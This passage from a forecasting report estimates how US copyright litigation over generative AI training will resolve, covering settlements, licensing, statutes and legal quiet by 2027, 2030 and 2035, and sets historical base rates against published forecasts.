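The forecast on Anthropic was wrong in the other direction. In Gibson's sample, about twenty suits ended voluntarily for each one that went to trial. Anthropic's trial was due to start on 1 December, just as the question's window closed, and the company faced a certified class and a possible award of tens of billions of dollars. The question was most likely to resolve No through a delay, either because the judge moved the trial or because the appeals court stepped in. Even with that risk, 25% was too low. Only 11 people took part, compared with an average of 155 on the site's older questions.

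Other forecasts are still open. Metaculus users gave a 33.2% chance of a settlement between Disney and Midjourney, but the page shows only five forecasters, and the question doesn't close until the end of 2028. Kalshi's *New York Times wins OpenAI lawsuit?* pays out only if the New York court finds OpenAI liable on at least one claim, so a settlement would not count. Gallagher wrote on Kalshi's news site that the price was 34 cents on the dollar around March 2025 and 70.5 cents in late April 2026. The later price is hard to reconcile with Manifold's 44% chance of a settlement, though the two prices are some months apart.

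After the Anthropic deal won preliminary approval in September 2025, Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic settles copyright suit for $1.5B. Who's next?* published settlement odds, calculated by ChatGPT, for ten suits or groups of suits. They ranged from 25% for the programmers suing GitHub to 70% for the record labels suing Suno and Udio, with 35% for the Times and 62% for Disney. Together, the odds implied about five settlements. Within two months, three of the six pairs of labels and start-ups had settled, which fits the highest estimate. Eleven months later, the same site's *Map of Copyright Ltgn v. AI cs in United States* (2026) marked no settlements in the other nine. The odds had no deadline, though, so the lack of other settlements doesn't yet show they were wrong.

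Lawyers have predicted a longer wait, with Davies and Naydonov, partners at White & Case, forecasting in November 2024 that the legal questions would take until 2033 to settle. They reasoned that the patent suits over smartphones took about 11 years to die down after the iPhone's launch, and that Oracle's copyright suit against Google also took 11. The smartphone comparison is useful because many parties were suing one another at once, but one or two chosen examples can't show how much the length of such disputes varies.

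They saw no reason to think the other AI suits would move faster than *Ross*, then in its fifth year, but Anthropic settled nine months later. That mistake concerned a single lawsuit. The 2033 date was for the law as a whole and is still plausible. In early 2026 another law firm, Morrison Foerster (2026), thought final answers on training were unlikely that year, and it was right. It also thought the number of cases might peak in 2026, but it is too early to check that.

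### Is AI likely to be faster or slower than the past?

AI companies have more money than most earlier defendants. In the week of its settlement, Anthropic announced that it had raised $13 billion at a valuation of $183 billion (Fortune, 2025). The settlement cost about an eighth of the new money and less than 1% of the company's value. By contrast, small webcasters could not pay what they legally owed, and Ross had closed before its case was decided. But wealth can also prolong a dispute, because it pays for lawyers and increases the possible award, making it harder for the two sides to agree on a price.

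Licensing bodies also already exist, whereas companies waited 19 years for a general photocopying licence partly because no organisation could sell one. The organisers of the Internet Licensing Collective found their first customer 14 months after launching its predecessor. Copyright owners may not need a new law to get paid. Rosenblatt and Singer argue that existing law eventually gave music owners enough leverage to make YouTube and Spotify negotiate.

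Other factors could slow a settlement over AI. AI has affected every kind of creative work at once, so a bargain may need the consent of many parties. Only one of the six earlier bargains that needed such consent reached terms within ten years. Copyright owners are also suing in many countries. Legal disputes over upload sites died down after 8 years in the United States but took 19 in the European Union, and a developer that serves both has to follow both sets of rules.

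The technology also changes faster than lawsuits are resolved. *Suno Is Now (Legally) Training AI on Licensed Music* (Boisvert, 2026) reports that Suno now trains on licensed music under its deal with Warner. Nine days later, *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright* (Campbell, 2026) described a new suit in which Sony Music and UMG say Suno found a roundabout way to train its latest models on unlicensed songs. In October the music publisher Reservoir sued Suno and Anthropic (Music Business Worldwide, *Suno and Anthropic sued by Reservoir over songs by Joni Mitchell*, 2026). A settlement over one model may leave the next one in dispute, much as the cable licence was out of date before it took effect.

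These arguments mostly concern different outcomes. Money and existing licensing bodies should speed up settlements and private deals, while the number of industries and countries involved and the changing technology should delay legislation and legal quiet. The forecasts below are therefore higher than the historical rate for large settlements and lower for statutes and legal quiet.

### Probabilities for 2027, 2030 and 2035

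The first event is a publicly reported settlement of at least $100 million between a generative AI developer and copyright owners, agreed after 5 December 2026. Industry-wide licensing means a training licence that any developer can buy, that covers most commercial output in news, books, music or film, and that at least one leading developer has bought. The statute would have to require or set payment for training, so a law that only made developers disclose their data would not count.

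| Event in the United States | By end of 2027 | By end of 2030 | By end of 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another settlement of at least $100 million | 35% | 80% | 93% |
| The Times and OpenAI settle | 12% | 42% | 52% |
| Industry-wide licensing for training in at least one sector | 7% | 28% | 50% |
| A statute on payment for training | 1% | 6% | 18% |
| Legal quiet | under 1% | 4% | 22% |

**Large settlements.** There has been one large settlement in four years, or 0.25 a year. If such settlements arrive at random at a steady rate r, the chance of at least one in t years is 1 − e^(−rt), which gives 23%, 64% and 90% for the three forecast periods. The forecasts are higher because the number of suits more than doubled between December 2025 and August 2026, and because the book authors' case against OpenAI is reaching the age at which shareholder class actions settle. *Will Anthropic's announced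 settlement of book authors' class action copyright suit*, written by the tracker Chat GPT Is Eating the World in August 2025, pointed out that the lead lawyer against Anthropic also represents authors suing OpenAI, and that both companies allegedly used some of the same pirate libraries. It also gave two reasons to doubt that OpenAI will settle. OpenAI reportedly destroyed its pirated books after training, whereas Anthropic kept them, and the combined demands on OpenAI may be too big to settle. Companies may also keep the amounts secret, as the record labels and start-ups did.

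For the Times, the eight slow lawsuits give 0%, 38% and 50%. A ruling on fair use should bring the two sides' expectations closer together, which makes a settlement in 2027 possible. Either side could also appeal for the sake of the precedent.

Based on the seventeen bargains, the chance of industry-wide licensing is 6%, 12% and 24% for one industry, and 22%, 39% and 66% for at least one of four if the industries are independent. News and music seem the most likely. News has a collective that already licenses articles for AI answers and could add training, and in music three companies own most of the popular recordings. The forecast for 2027 is near the bottom of the range because Yahoo, the collective's only announced customer, doesn't train the model it relies on.

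Congress has required payment by law within 13 years of launch for three of twelve technologies: digital tape after 5 years, piano rolls and records after 8, and satellite television after 9. It did not do so within that time for the other nine: cable, streaming songs, company photocopying, cassettes, video recorders, downloads, upload sites, book scanning, and records on AM and FM radio. The share with a payment law was therefore 8% within 5 years, 17% within 8, and 25% within 13. Each of the three laws followed a compromise among a few industries, and an AI law would have to satisfy more. The leading AI bills deal with disclosure instead of payment, and the White House wants the courts to decide.

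**Legal quiet.** The published durations give 0%, 17% and 33%. Judge Stein has not ruled on fair use in the Times case. In *Kadrey*, as of July, the parties were not appealing the fair use ruling early, and the court had scheduled a trial on other issues (Contreras 2026). If Stein rules in early 2027, an ordinary appeal would last into 2028, and a Supreme Court decision could easily take until 2029 or 2030. Quiet by 2030 would require the Supreme Court's decision to be the last important ruling.

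Judge Stein's ruling is the event most likely to change these numbers soon. Two trial judges have ruled for developers on generative AI training, and the government supports OpenAI, but the appeal in *Ross* went against the developer. Suppose the chance that he finds training to be fair use is 55%. If he does, the 2030 forecast should fall to about 72% for large settlements and 18% for industry-wide licensing. If he doesn't, they should rise to about 90% and 40%. Weighted by 55% and 45%, each pair averages to the figure in the table, as consistent forecasts should.

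Other events would move single rows:

- If a court certified a class of authors against OpenAI and set a trial date, the chance of a large settlement by the end of 2027 should rise to at least 50%.
- If a leading developer bought a collective licence that covered training, industry-wide licensing by 2030 would become more likely than not.
- If a bill on payment passed a committee in either house, the chance of a statute by 2030 should rise to perhaps 20%. Committee votes brought broadcasters to offer a royalty in 2010, though no law followed.
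- If the Supreme Court broadly approved training, as it approved video recorders in 1984, legal quiet by 2035 could rise to about 45%. A ruling against developers would be harder to read, because they would then press Congress for a licence.
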